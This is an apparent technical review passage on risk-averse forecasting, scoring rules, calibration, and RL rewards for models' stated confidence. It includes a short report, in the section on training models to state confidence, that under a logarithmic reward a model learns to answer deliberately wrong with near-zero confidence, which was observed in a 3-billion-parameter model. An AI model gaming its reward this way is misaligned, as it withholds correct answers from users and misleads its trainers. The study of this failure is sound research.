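For t above −1, the tilted log loss has the same minimisers as the α-loss with α = 1/(1+t). If L is the average α-loss, the average of q^(−t) is 1 + tL, so the tilted objective equals (1/t) log(1 + tL), which increases with L. This holds for any classifier, however restricted, although training on small batches may follow a different path. Li and colleagues used t = −2 for all their experiments with negative tilts, including the one on CIFAR-10. With the log loss, that is beyond the collapse at γ = −1, so the optimum puts all the probability on one label. This does no harm if only the predicted label matters, but the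 probabilities would be useless.

An unrestricted classifier ends up with the same exponent for every input. To see why, let m(x) be the share of examples with input x. The average of q^(−γ) is

Σ m(x) × [ Σ p(y|x) q(y|x)^(−γ) ],

where the outer sum runs over inputs and the inner one over labels. An unrestricted classifier can choose its report for each input without affecting any other, so it can optimise each inner sum separately. Each one is the forecaster's original problem, and its solution is proportional to p(y|x)^(1/(1+γ)) for γ above −1. The share m(x) scales the whole bracket and doesn't affect the solution, so rare inputs get the same exponent as common ones.

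This result depends on two conditions. First, p must be the frequencies in the population. In a typical set of photographs, each image appears once, with one label, so that label's observed frequency is 1. Any positive power of 1 is still 1, so a network flexible enough to memorise the set will report certainty at every γ above −1. Second, the exponential must apply to each example's loss separately. Averaging the losses over 32 randomly drawn examples before taking the exponential divides γ by 32, so with γ = 1 the exponent on p becomes 0.97 instead of 0.5.

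Limited capacity doesn't always break the rule. Logistic regression reports log-odds that are linear in the input. If the true log-odds are also linear, then so is half of them, and the classifier can report exactly that at γ = 1. The rule fails when the classifier can't represent the tempered distribution. Training then fits some examples better at the expense of others, and γ affects which ones. Li and colleagues show that each example's gradient has a weight proportional to e^(t f), which is q^(−γ) for the log loss. At γ = 1, an example with a reported probability of 0.1 has nine times the weight of one at 0.9. At γ = −0.5, it has a third of the weight.

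Suppose that 78 per cent of inputs belong to a common group and 22 per cent to a rare one. In each group the labels look evenly split until the classifier learns that group's pattern. The common pattern predicts the label correctly 80 per cent of the time and the rare one 99 per cent, but the classifier has room for only one of them and must report one half for the other group. At γ = 0 it does better to learn the common pattern, for an average log score of −0.543 against −0.553. At γ = 1 training minimises the average of 1/q, where q is the probability reported for the correct label. The classifier then does better to learn the rare pattern, because even with the best tempered reports the average is 1.844 for the common pattern and 1.824 for the rare one. The common pattern still mispredicts one label in five in its group, and at γ = 1 each of those labels has a reported probability of one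 third and therefore a weight of 3. Sharpening the reports afterwards would undo the tempering, but the classifier would still not have learned the common pattern.

### Stated probabilities and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning samples a model's outputs, gives each a reward and makes the better-rewarded outputs more frequent. Suppose a language model reads a question, states a probability for each outcome, and receives the logarithm of the probability it stated for what happened. Standard methods maximise the average reward, which is a risk-neutral objective, so the best policy is to state p, and reinforcement learning doesn't temper the stated probabilities by itself. If the objective is entropic and its expectation covers the outcomes as well as the model's samples, the reward is the forecaster's score and the best policy tempers p, again with exponent 1/(1+γ).

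An engineer can easily apply the exponential to the wrong source of randomness and lose the tempering. Many training methods draw several outputs for one question and compare their rewards, with the recorded outcome held fixed. Suppose the engineer applies the entropic formula within each such group and then takes an ordinary average over the data. The only risk in the formula is then the randomness of the model's own outputs, and a model that always states the same probabilities has none. For γ above −1, the certainty equivalent within a group is at most log q̄(x), where q̄(x) is the average probability that the model states for the recorded outcome x. Because the logarithmic score is proper, the average of this bound over outcomes is at most Σ p(x) log p(x). The model reaches that maximum by stating p every time, so the objective does not temper its probabilities. At γ = 1 and p = 0.8,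 the optimal report is two thirds if the exponential covers the outcomes, and 0.8 if it covers only the samples.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to use an entropic objective to train a model on log-score rewards for stated probabilities, so the prediction for such a model remains untested. Related work uses other rewards or losses. Bahrami and colleagues develop their theory for general random rewards, and *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) applies the entropic formula to a squared error in a generative model.

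### Rewarding only correct answers

Language models trained to reason usually receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let q_i now be the probability that the model, when sampled, gives answer i, and p_i the frequency with which answer i is recorded as correct. The expected reward is Σ p_i q_i, which is the linear objective for γ = −1. The best policy is therefore always to give the most likely answer. This is what the engineer wants for a mathematics problem with one certain answer, but when the correct answer is uncertain, the frequencies of the model's answers no longer reflect that uncertainty.

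One repair is to change the reward. For a model that chooses among fixed options, *SanSi* (2026) subtracts from the correctness reward the probability that the model gave to its sampled answer. Greater confidence in that answer then lowers the reward, whether the answer is right or wrong. The average gradient becomes that of a quadratic score, whose optimum is the true distribution.

Other methods keep the 0-or-1 reward but change how training uses it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several algorithms in effect maximise the average of h(P), where P is the chance that a sampled answer is correct and h is an increasing function. Plain correctness reward has h(P) = P. A simple method, sampling answers until some are correct and then training on those, has an h close to log P. With h(P) = log P, the model's answers would match the frequencies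 p.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects these two cases through the series

log P = −(1−P) − (1−P)²/2 − (1−P)³/3 − …

The first term alone is the correctness objective, apart from a constant. The paper's method averages the gradient over only the successful samples. With m samples per question, this average is, in expectation, the gradient of the first m terms. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise.

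Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, do use an exponential utility, but their reward is correctness and not a log score. They maximise (1/β) log E[e^(βr)] for each question, where r is the reward and a positive β means risk seeking, so γ = −β. Since r is 0 or 1, this equals

(1/β) log [1 + (e^β − 1)P].

For small β the objective is close to P, and for large β it behaves like log P unless P is tiny. Risk seeking therefore spreads the answers out, because a rare success gets more weight than it would in an average. It has the opposite effect on a forecaster with a log score.

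*How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (Lin and Ie, 2026) studies the family of losses closest to the forecaster's problem. The loss is (1 − P^(1−c))/(1−c), where P is the model's chance of producing the right answer and c, which Lin and Ie call commitment, runs from 0 to 1. This is the negative of an exponential utility of log P with γ = c − 1, so c is the temperature T. They prove that the best distribution over answers is proportional to p^(1/c). The forecaster's problem differs in that her utility applies to a probability she has stated.

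The next table applies all these objectives to a question whose recorded answer is A in 80 per cent of cases and B in the rest, assuming an unrestricted model.

| Objective | Setting | Share of samples that answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | – | 1 |
| Truncated series | m = 4 | 1 |
| Truncated series | m = 8 | 0.843 |
| Truncated series | m = 16 | 0.805 |
| Risk-seeking correctness | β = 1 | 1 |
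| Risk-seeking correctness | β = 2 | 0.894 |
| Risk-seeking correctness | β = 4 | 0.811 |
| Power family | c = 0.5 | 0.941 |
| Power family | c = 0.75 | 0.864 |
| Log P | – | 0.800 |

Only the power family tempers the distribution. In that family, the model answers B some of the time for every c above zero. With the truncated series, it starts answering B only when m exceeds 4, the odds of A. With risk-seeking correctness, it starts only when β exceeds log 4, or about 1.39.

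Jiang and colleagues trained their models on mathematics, where they wanted variety to help find solutions rather than to express doubt. They compared their method with GRPO, a standard algorithm that rates each sampled answer against others for the same question. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average accuracy of a single sample on six benchmarks rose from 26.6 per cent with GRPO to 28.6 per cent with their method, and the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right rose from 45.3 to 48.3 per cent. For a smaller model, single-sample accuracy hardly changed, at 21.4 and 21.3 per cent, but the 32-sample figure rose from 37.5 to 42.0 per cent. They favour β = 2 because larger values slowed the growth of the training reward.

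Lin and Ie use their parameter to explain why a model that almost never answers correctly learns slowly from correctness rewards, which it almost never receives. Relative to the correctness objective, their loss multiplies each question's gradient by P^(−c). If P starts at one in a billion and the gradient of log P keeps a constant size, P takes about a billion units of time to reach one half at c = 0, about 700 at c = 0.75 and about 20 at c = 1. The same factor also makes the model learn wrong labels faster. In their experiments on financial questions, corrupting 20 per cent of the labels lowered performance by less than one percentage point at c = 0.75 and by six to seven points at c = 1. These two effects give a reason for the usual practice of training on worked examples before using correctness rewards.

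### Several answers in one response

Another approach keeps the correctness reward, which favours the likeliest output, but changes what counts as an output. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model with 8 billion parameters to list K different answers in a single response, and reward it for each correct one. If exactly one answer is correct, the expected reward is the sum of the probabilities p_i of the listed answers, so the best response lists the K likeliest answers.

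They tested K = 3 on medical cases that allow several reasonable diagnoses. Their measure of correct diagnoses per case was 0.62 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer, and 0.79 for one response from a model trained to give three. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses, without retraining it, raised its figure only to 0.67. With 30 diagnoses from each model, the three-answer model produced about eight different ones per case and the single-answer model about four. The three-answer model's first diagnosis was right 42 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, training for three answers instead raised first-answer accuracy, from 29 to 49 per cent, and also raised the number of correct programs per set of three from 0.98 to 1.35.

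A list of answers doesn't show how likely each one is. If two answers are allowed, the best response is the same pair whether their probabilities are 80% and 20% or 51% and 49%. Puri and colleagues therefore also train a version that states a confidence for each answer, and they subtract the average squared error of those confidences from the reward. A risk-neutral model maximizes its expected reward by stating p_i, the probability that answer i is correct, for each answer it lists. It still gains more from listing likely answers than unlikely ones whose confidences would have a small expected error, because each answer contributes p_i − p_i(1−p_i)/K to the expected reward, where K is the number of answers listed, and this rises with p_i.

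## Temperature scaling and miscalibration in trained models

Temperature scaling corrects a trained model's probabilities when they are too flat or too sharp. It raises them to a power and renormalizes them, without retraining the model. If the only error in the reports is tempering by a single γ, temperature scaling recovers the belief exactly. Trained models usually have other errors too, and you can't tell which from the best-fitting temperature.

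### How temperature scaling works

A neural network gives each label i a number z_i, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by

q_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j).

Temperature scaling divides every logit z_i by the same positive number T. Since e^(z_i/T) is e^(z_i) raised to the power 1/T, the new probabilities are proportional to q_i^(1/T), where q_i is the original probability. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) confirms that starting from the probabilities instead of the logits gives the same result, so the method also works on a forecaster who reports only probabilities.

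The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest average log loss on held-out examples not used in training. This T is easy to find because the loss is convex in 1/T. At the best T, the average log loss equals the loss expected under the corrected probabilities. An overconfident network has a higher loss than its probabilities imply, and raising T removes the difference.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so it doesn't change the network's accuracy. But if the network labels every held-out example correctly, the loss keeps falling as T goes to zero, and the fit pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this, when the held-out set is small, by requiring T to be at least 1. That rule would be a mistake for reports flattened by risk aversion, because correcting them requires a T below 1.

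A forecaster with risk parameter γ reports q proportional to p^(1/(1+γ)). Raising q to the power 1+γ gives back p, so the temperature that undoes her tempering is

T = 1/(1+γ).

Tempering with temperature 1+γ is corrected by applying the reciprocal temperature, T = 1/(1+γ). At γ = 1, T is 1/2, so the correction squares the reported probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Reports of 2/3 and 1/3 become 4/9 and 1/9, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2.

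### The calibration slope

For yes-or-no events, statisticians have long used an equivalent method. They record the log-odds of each report and whether the event happened, and fit the logistic regression

log-odds of the event = intercept + slope × log-odds of the report.

Calibrated reports give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the forecaster's beliefs are calibrated but she tempers them, the log-odds of the event are 1+γ times those of her report, so the slope is 1+γ. At γ = 1, the slope is 2, and the events she reports at two thirds happen 80 per cent of the time. Mattei and Loureiro trace the method to Cox, who in 1958 tested whether the slope was 1. Cox wrote that a slope above 1 meant the probabilities "do not vary enough". With the intercept held at 0, the slope is the reciprocal of the fitted temperature. Platt scaling uses both the slope and the intercept to correct the reports.

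The slope can be measured fairly precisely. If a forecaster with γ = 1 answered a thousand independent questions, with a belief of 0.8 on half and 0.2 on the other half, the estimated slope would be 2 with a standard error of about 0.11.

A fitted temperature alone does not show a forecaster's risk attitude, because the slope also depends on how well calibrated her beliefs are. If the log-odds of events are s times the log-odds of her beliefs, the regression slope is s(1+γ). With s = 1/2 and γ = 1, for example, the slope is 1, the same as for a risk-neutral forecaster with calibrated beliefs.

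A single temperature also cannot correct every set of tempered reports. Suppose half the reports come from a forecaster with γ = 0 and half from one with γ = 1, and both correctly believe the probability is 0.8 on every question. The first reports 0.8 and the second reports 0.667. The best single temperature for the pool is about 0.80, which changes the first forecaster's reports from the correct 0.8 to 0.849 and the second's from 0.667 to 0.703.

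A baseline forecast other than even odds causes a different problem. Rearranging the baseline formula gives

log-odds of belief = (1+γ) × log-odds of report − γ × log-odds of baseline.

If every question has the same baseline, the slope is still 1+γ and the intercept absorbs the last term. Platt scaling then recovers the belief, but temperature scaling can't, because it has no intercept. If the baseline varies between questions, the regression must include the baseline's log-odds as a second variable, whose coefficient should be −γ.

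### Tokens and whole texts

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The temperature setting that users adjust applies to each token's distribution separately, which differs from raising the probability of the whole text to a power.

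Suppose the first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. A has only one possible continuation, while B has two equally likely ones. The three complete texts therefore have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Squaring these and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 0.667. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities one token at a time leaves A at 0.5, because A and B are equally likely as first tokens.

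The difference comes from where the rescaling happens. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, the per-token method divides by a new total at each step, and that total depends on the tokens already written. The whole-text method divides once. For an exponent α, it gives a first token a the weight

p(a)^α × e^((1−α)H_α),

where H_α is the Rényi entropy, familiar from Campbell's bound, of what can follow a. For α above 1, the second factor penalises tokens with many possible continuations. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) derives this preference for predictable continuations. The two methods can even favour different tokens, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) demonstrates with an example. If A has probability 0.4 and one continuation, and B has 0.6 and three equally likely ones, squaring whole texts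 gives A 0.571 and squaring token by token gives it 0.308.

Correcting a tempered report with the wrong method can make it worse. In the first example, a forecaster with γ = 1 who is scored on the complete text gives A a probability of 0.414, because B is split into two outcomes. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and renormalizing restores A to 0.5. Applying a temperature of 1/2 to each token instead lowers A further, to 0.333.

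In theory, the whole-text correction could match the randomness of a model's writing to its loss on human text without raising that loss. It is rarely possible in practice, because it requires an intractable sum over every text the model could write, as Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) note in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They measured the mismatch in four families of models, with between about 0.4 and 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have no further training after pretraining, wrote text that became more random as it went on, while human text stayed about equally predictable throughout. Larger models were hardly better on encyclopaedia articles and stories, and moderately better on computer code. Training to follow instructions reduced the randomness, and the largest instruction-trained models have too little. Cao and colleagues attribute the excess randomness to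 errors that accumulate as a model continues from its own output, a cause unrelated to any preference about risk.

Mattei and Loureiro point out that raising the per-token temperature can even make whole texts less varied. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.9 and a hundred equally likely continuations, or B, with probability 0.1 and only one continuation. At T = 2, A's probability falls to 0.75, and the entropy of the complete text falls from 4.47 to 4.02 nats.

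When a model writes "67 per cent" as its forecast, the engineer can apply the power to that number and ignore the probabilities of the tokens that spell it.

### Overconfident classifiers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained networks to classify images and documents, fitted T on a validation set and measured the expected calibration error on a test set. To compute this error, they sorted predictions into 15 bins by the network's confidence in its chosen label, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Some of their results are below, in per cent.

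| Data | Network | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet (images) | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28 | 1.99 |
| Stanford Sentiment (film reviews) | TreeLSTM | 6.63 | 1.84 |
| Reuters (news) | Deep averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Raising the probabilities to a single power removed most of the miscalibration in these networks. Fitting a separate multiplier for each label gave nearly the same value for all of them. A correction with thousands of parameters overfitted and left the 110-layer network with a calibration error of 25.49 per cent.

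The 110-layer network was overconfident, so it needed a T above 1 and had a slope below 1. Guo and colleagues describe training it with the ordinary average log loss, for which γ is zero. A risk-seeker with γ between −1 and 0 would also have a slope below 1, but the network's objective contained no curved utility. A single power still corrected its overconfidence.

They attribute the miscalibration to overfitting. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. During one training run on CIFAR-100, the log loss on test images got worse while the share of misclassified images fell from 29 to 27 per cent. Larger networks and weaker regularisation, meaning weaker penalties on large parameters, were associated with worse calibration, though they don't claim to have proved causation. Mattei and Loureiro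 think the full explanation is more complicated. In theoretical studies of logistic regression with many parameters, calibration does not always get worse as the model grows.

Early findings on language models were more favourable. According to Mattei and Loureiro's summary, models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token of existing text. This holds for both their next-token predictions and their answers to questions. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning tend to damage this calibration.

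### Training models to state their confidence

A correctness-only reward gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their model gives an answer and a confidence c, and its reward is the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) minus the squared difference between c and the result. This squared difference is the Brier score, the usual quadratic score for yes-or-no events.

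They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table gives accuracy and calibration error on questions of this kind, and the average calibration error on six other sets.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other sets |
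|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model was wrong on 37 per cent of questions, and its calibration error and average squared error were both 0.37, as one would expect if it claimed certainty every time. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling could have lowered a constant claim of 99 per cent to 63 per cent, the model's actual accuracy, but it could not have identified which answers were doubtful. With the Brier term, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, the Brier term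 reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would be risky here, because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If its best answer has an even chance of being right, giving that answer and reporting 50 per cent confidence yields an average reward of 0.5 for correctness and −0.693 for confidence, a total of −0.193. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of nearly zero yields about zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the deliberately wrong answer yields more whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below about 0.65. They also observed this behaviour in a model with 3 billion parameters. With this reward, the model answered 20 per cent of the easy questions and 2 per cent of the hard ones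 correctly on a data set like Damani's, compared with 63 and 21 per cent with a correctness reward. On one mathematics set it answered almost nothing correctly. Shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size prevented the collapse.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives both kinds of reward from the user's tolerance for errors. A user with threshold t wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. Averaging a suitable reward uniformly over all thresholds gives the Brier rule, and giving more weight to very low and very high thresholds gives a logarithmic rule with its extremes cut off. The threshold describes the user's attitude to risk, but the model still maximises an average reward, so its best policy is to state its true chance of being right.

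### Unequal penalties within proper rules

Every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize other reports. Tan and colleagues use this to build a series of rewards, ranging from those that penalize overconfidence lightly to those that penalize underconfidence lightly. The table shows how much reward a model loses on average under three of their rules and the plain logarithmic score when its answer has a 0.7 chance of being right but it states 0.5 or 0.9.

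| Rule | Loss from stating 0.5 | Loss from stating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.047 | 0.130 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.082 | 0.154 |

A model that always found the optimum would state 0.7 under all four. Tan and colleagues expected the differences to matter when training falls short of that optimum. They trained three small models, from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, on up to four sets of mathematics and reading questions, and compared average confidence with accuracy. The models generally became less overconfident along the series. The exception was Qwen 3 on a mathematics set, where many of its answers had an invalid format. A correctness reward with no term for confidence produced the most overconfidence. On a set of mathematics problems, the Brier rule and the hybrid both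 produced good calibration, even though the hybrid punishes overconfidence much more heavily.

The last row of the table shows how a risk-neutral model could look risk-averse. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 0.1 above or below its target, with equal probability. If its answers have a 0.8 chance of being right, the target with the highest average logarithmic score is about 0.768. The best target is below 0.8 because an error towards certainty lowers the average score more than an equal error towards one half. An observer who saw an average confidence of 77 per cent and an accuracy of 80 per cent might infer a small positive γ, although the model was only maximising its average score. Under the Brier score, the best target would be exactly 0.8.

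### Forecasters that hedge

The clearest reports of underconfidence concern language models that forecast news events. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten agents search the news independently and estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. The paper concludes that language models hedge too much towards one half. In one case, the model estimated a 98 per cent chance that a swimming record would survive the next few weeks, then cut it to 97 to cover unknown risks.

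Their remedy is extremising, which means sharpening the probabilities with a power above 1. A power of √3 (about 1.73) turns a forecast of 0.6 into 0.67 and one of 0.8 into 0.92. On a set of questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, that power lowered the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (lower is better). The best power for the system, chosen with hindsight, was 2.27. For human superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, the best power was 1.72. If risk aversion were the whole cause, these powers would imply a γ of about 1.27 for the system and 0.72 for the people.

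Averaging is another possible explanation. Suppose two honest forecasters start from even odds and each finds independent evidence that raises her probability to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Their combined evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, but their average forecast is 0.8. Squaring the odds of the average forecast gives the right answer, so the calibration slope is 2 even though both forecasters are calibrated and risk-neutral. The ten agents share a model and much of their evidence, so the effect should be weaker for them. The power of √3 comes from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts.

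*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Applying the same power worsened its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The model, questions and method all differed from those in the earlier study, so the reversal has several possible causes. One is that this forecaster's reports came from single runs, so there was no averaging to correct.

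Extremising also made the forecasts less consistent with one another. When several questions covered all possible outcomes of an event, the sum of their probabilities was further from 1. For example, if three outcomes are equally likely and each has its own yes-or-no question, a power of √3 lowers each forecast from 0.333 to 0.231, and the total falls to 0.69. Yuan and colleagues did better by training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together, which lowered the Brier score to 0.1375 and removed most of the inconsistencies.

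In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models gave lower probabilities than prediction markets to events that went on to happen, which the paper describes as systematic conservatism. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who knows less than the market will tend to do this when the events are selected because they happened, so the gap could come from either hedging or ignorance.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident. One was nearly certain of events that happened half the time. But when the prompt asked for the forecast as a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50 per cent to events that happened 80 per cent of the time. Raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them cannot correct this, because one half stays one half. The story format may have biased the models against "yes". A forecaster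 with γ = 1, a belief of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 would also report one half, but that explanation is more complicated, and there is no sign that the models' training involved such a baseline.

Corrections with an intercept can remove such a bias. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.034, and that of Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.119 to 0.051. The share of Claude's forecasts on the correct side rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. If the threshold was one half, as is usual, a power alone could not have changed that share, so the intercept contributed to the increase. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found a model overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from an economic database. Its correction uses one slope for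 all sources and a separate intercept for each. If the probabilities for one source are too extreme in both directions, that source needs its own slope.

### Varying the stakes

Alur and colleagues suggest that hedging probably comes from training on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of a model's answers, but they don't test this. Raters may prefer cautious wording, which would change what the model says without any penalty for variable scores. Or the model may have learned to overestimate how often surprises occur, as the swimming example suggests, and report that estimate without adjusting it. Neither would be the risk aversion that an exponential utility describes.

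An engineer could distinguish risk aversion from most other explanations for tempering by training copies of the same model with the reward b log q(x), for several values of b, and measuring each copy's calibration slope on held-out questions. Multiplying a logarithmic score by b has the same effect as multiplying γ by b, so if beliefs are calibrated and risk attitude causes the tempering, the slope should be 1+γb. A model with γ = 0.4 would have slopes of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 at b = 0.5, 1 and 2. If the model maximises its average reward, the slope should not depend on b, because b doesn't change which report is best. Unequal penalties for over- and underconfidence should not create a trend either, because b scales both equally.

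The test also works when beliefs are miscalibrated, as long as the miscalibration is the same in every copy. The slope is then s(1+γb), a straight line in b with value s at b = 0. Slopes of 1.2 at b = 1 and 1.8 at b = 2 would give s = 0.6 and γ = 1. The first slope alone would also be consistent with calibrated beliefs and γ = 0.2.

The engineer must make sure that changing b has no other effect on training. Larger rewards can produce larger training steps and so more overfitting, which would lower the slope as b rises and hide risk aversion. Many methods also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. If that penalty stays fixed while the reward grows, the model moves further from how it originally stated confidence, which may also change the slope. The engineer should therefore scale the penalty and any reward for correctness by the same factor b, and adjust the step size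 to compensate. It would also help to train some copies with a known γ of 1, using an entropic objective whose expectation covers the outcomes. If their slopes were not near 1.5, 2 and 3 at b = 0.5, 1 and 2, the experiment would not be sensitive enough to rule out risk aversion in the other copies.

Stating different stakes in the prompt would be easier than retraining, but a flat slope would then be hard to interpret, because the model might be ignoring the stakes. Wu and colleagues trained a model with prompts that stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which varied from question to question and determined the model's reward. The trained model still declined to answer about equally often whatever penalty the prompt stated.

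None of the experiments on stated confidence described here multiplies the whole reward by different factors. Tan and colleagues come closest by varying the weight of the Brier and logarithmic terms, but they keep the reward for correctness fixed. Increasing the weight therefore changes whether an honest attempt at the question is worthwhile, and the resulting drop in accuracy would obscure any effect of risk attitude on the slope.

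## Recovering beliefs from risk-averse forecasters

An employer can recover a risk-averse forecaster's beliefs by correcting her reports or by changing her pay so that honest reports become optimal. How much either method helps depends on how far risk aversion moves people's reports.

### How far risk aversion moves reports

Bickel calculated the largest shift that exponential utility can cause in a single probability under three scoring rules. On his usual scale, with one unit for certainty in the right answer, he described the forecaster by her risk tolerance, the reciprocal of her risk aversion per unit of pay. With two outcomes, his equations give these largest shifts:

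| Scoring rule | Risk tolerance of 1 unit | Risk tolerance of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.19 | 0.030 |
| Quadratic | 0.22 | 0.036 |
| Spherical | 0.24 | 0.038 |

The stakes matter far more than the choice of rule. Bickel suggests keeping every shift in a reported probability below 0.03 because, in Bickel's view, people can't assess their own beliefs more precisely than that. For a payment of a + b log q, this means b should be less than about 14 per cent of the forecaster's risk tolerance with two outcomes and 7.5 per cent with four. For a risk tolerance of $10,000, those limits are about $1,400 and $750, and Bickel thinks few experiments or consulting projects would pay that much.

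His reassurance depends on the $10,000 figure. For small gambles, Karimi and Dimitrov use a range of risk aversion that corresponds to risk tolerances between about $22 and $5,000. At the lower end, b would have to stay below about $3, and an ordinary laboratory experiment could easily exceed that.

These shifts are calculated from an assumed utility, and Bickel notes that people may shade their reports more than the theory predicts. Offerman and Palley (2015), in *Lossed in translation*, state that earlier experiments did find risk aversion biasing reports towards one half. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2012), in *Scoring Rules for Subjective Probability Distributions*, accept that risk aversion can strongly distort reports about yes-or-no events. But for continuous quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, they find that plausible levels of risk aversion leave most of the important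 features of the belief intact under a popular scoring rule. The logarithmic score would preserve some features better than others. For example, if the belief is a normal distribution, tempering keeps its mean but multiplies its variance by 1+γ.

### Two experiments on predicting moves in games

Risk aversion can also change what an experiment appears to show about beliefs. In 2002, Nyarko and Schotter had people play simple two-player games repeatedly and paid them for predicting their opponents' moves, using the quadratic score. The stated beliefs were extreme and volatile. They were also informative, since the best response to a player's stated belief matched her actual move about 75 per cent of the time.

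In Palfrey and Wang's experiment, new subjects predicted the next moves in records of these games. Their reports were most dispersed under the linear payment and matched the actual frequencies of moves less well than under the quadratic and logarithmic scores. The distributions of reports also differed between the quadratic and logarithmic scores.

Reports were better calibrated under the proper rules, but the beliefs behind them may not have been. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suspect that risk aversion hid some overreaction to recent moves. Suppose a subject with logarithmic utility, who reports honestly under the linear payment, assigns probability 0.9 to moves that happen 75 per cent of the time. Under the linear payment she reports 0.9 and looks overconfident. Under a proper rule she reports a probability closer to one half, so she looks better calibrated than she is.

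Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller say that their concern comes purely from theory. Apart from the exaggeration expected of risk-neutral subjects under the linear payment, Palfrey and Wang's design may have contributed to the results. To limit losses, they allowed only reports between 0.1 and 0.9 under the logarithmic score, which reduces dispersion whatever the subjects' attitude to risk. Measuring each subject's risk aversion separately would help to choose between the explanations. If shading hides overreaction, the least risk-averse subjects should give the most extreme reports under the proper rules.

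### Two football forecasters

Bland (2026), in *Estimating some risk preferences to make better decisions*, measured his own risk preferences and those of a fellow forecaster, Tony Corke. Both were interested in Monash University's Australian Rules football competition, which awards 1 + log₂ q points for a match, where q is the probability given to the actual result. Each man made 80 choices between pairs of lotteries over −1, 0.1 and 0.8 points, and Bland fitted an exponential utility to the choices.

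Bland's own estimated risk aversion was 0.26 per point, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Corke's was −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Because the competition uses base-2 logarithms, dividing these two estimates by log 2 gives γ, which is about 0.38 for Bland and −0.12 for Corke. If both believe an outcome has probability 0.8, Bland should report 0.733 and Corke 0.827.

Neither estimate rules out risk neutrality. One standard deviation either side of Bland's estimate gives reports from 0.70 to 0.78 for the same belief, so even after 80 choices there is considerable doubt about how much he should shade his reports. Getting this wrong has little effect on his average score. Moving from 0.8 to 0.733 lowers it by only 0.018 points a match, and Bland notes how flat the average is near the honest report.

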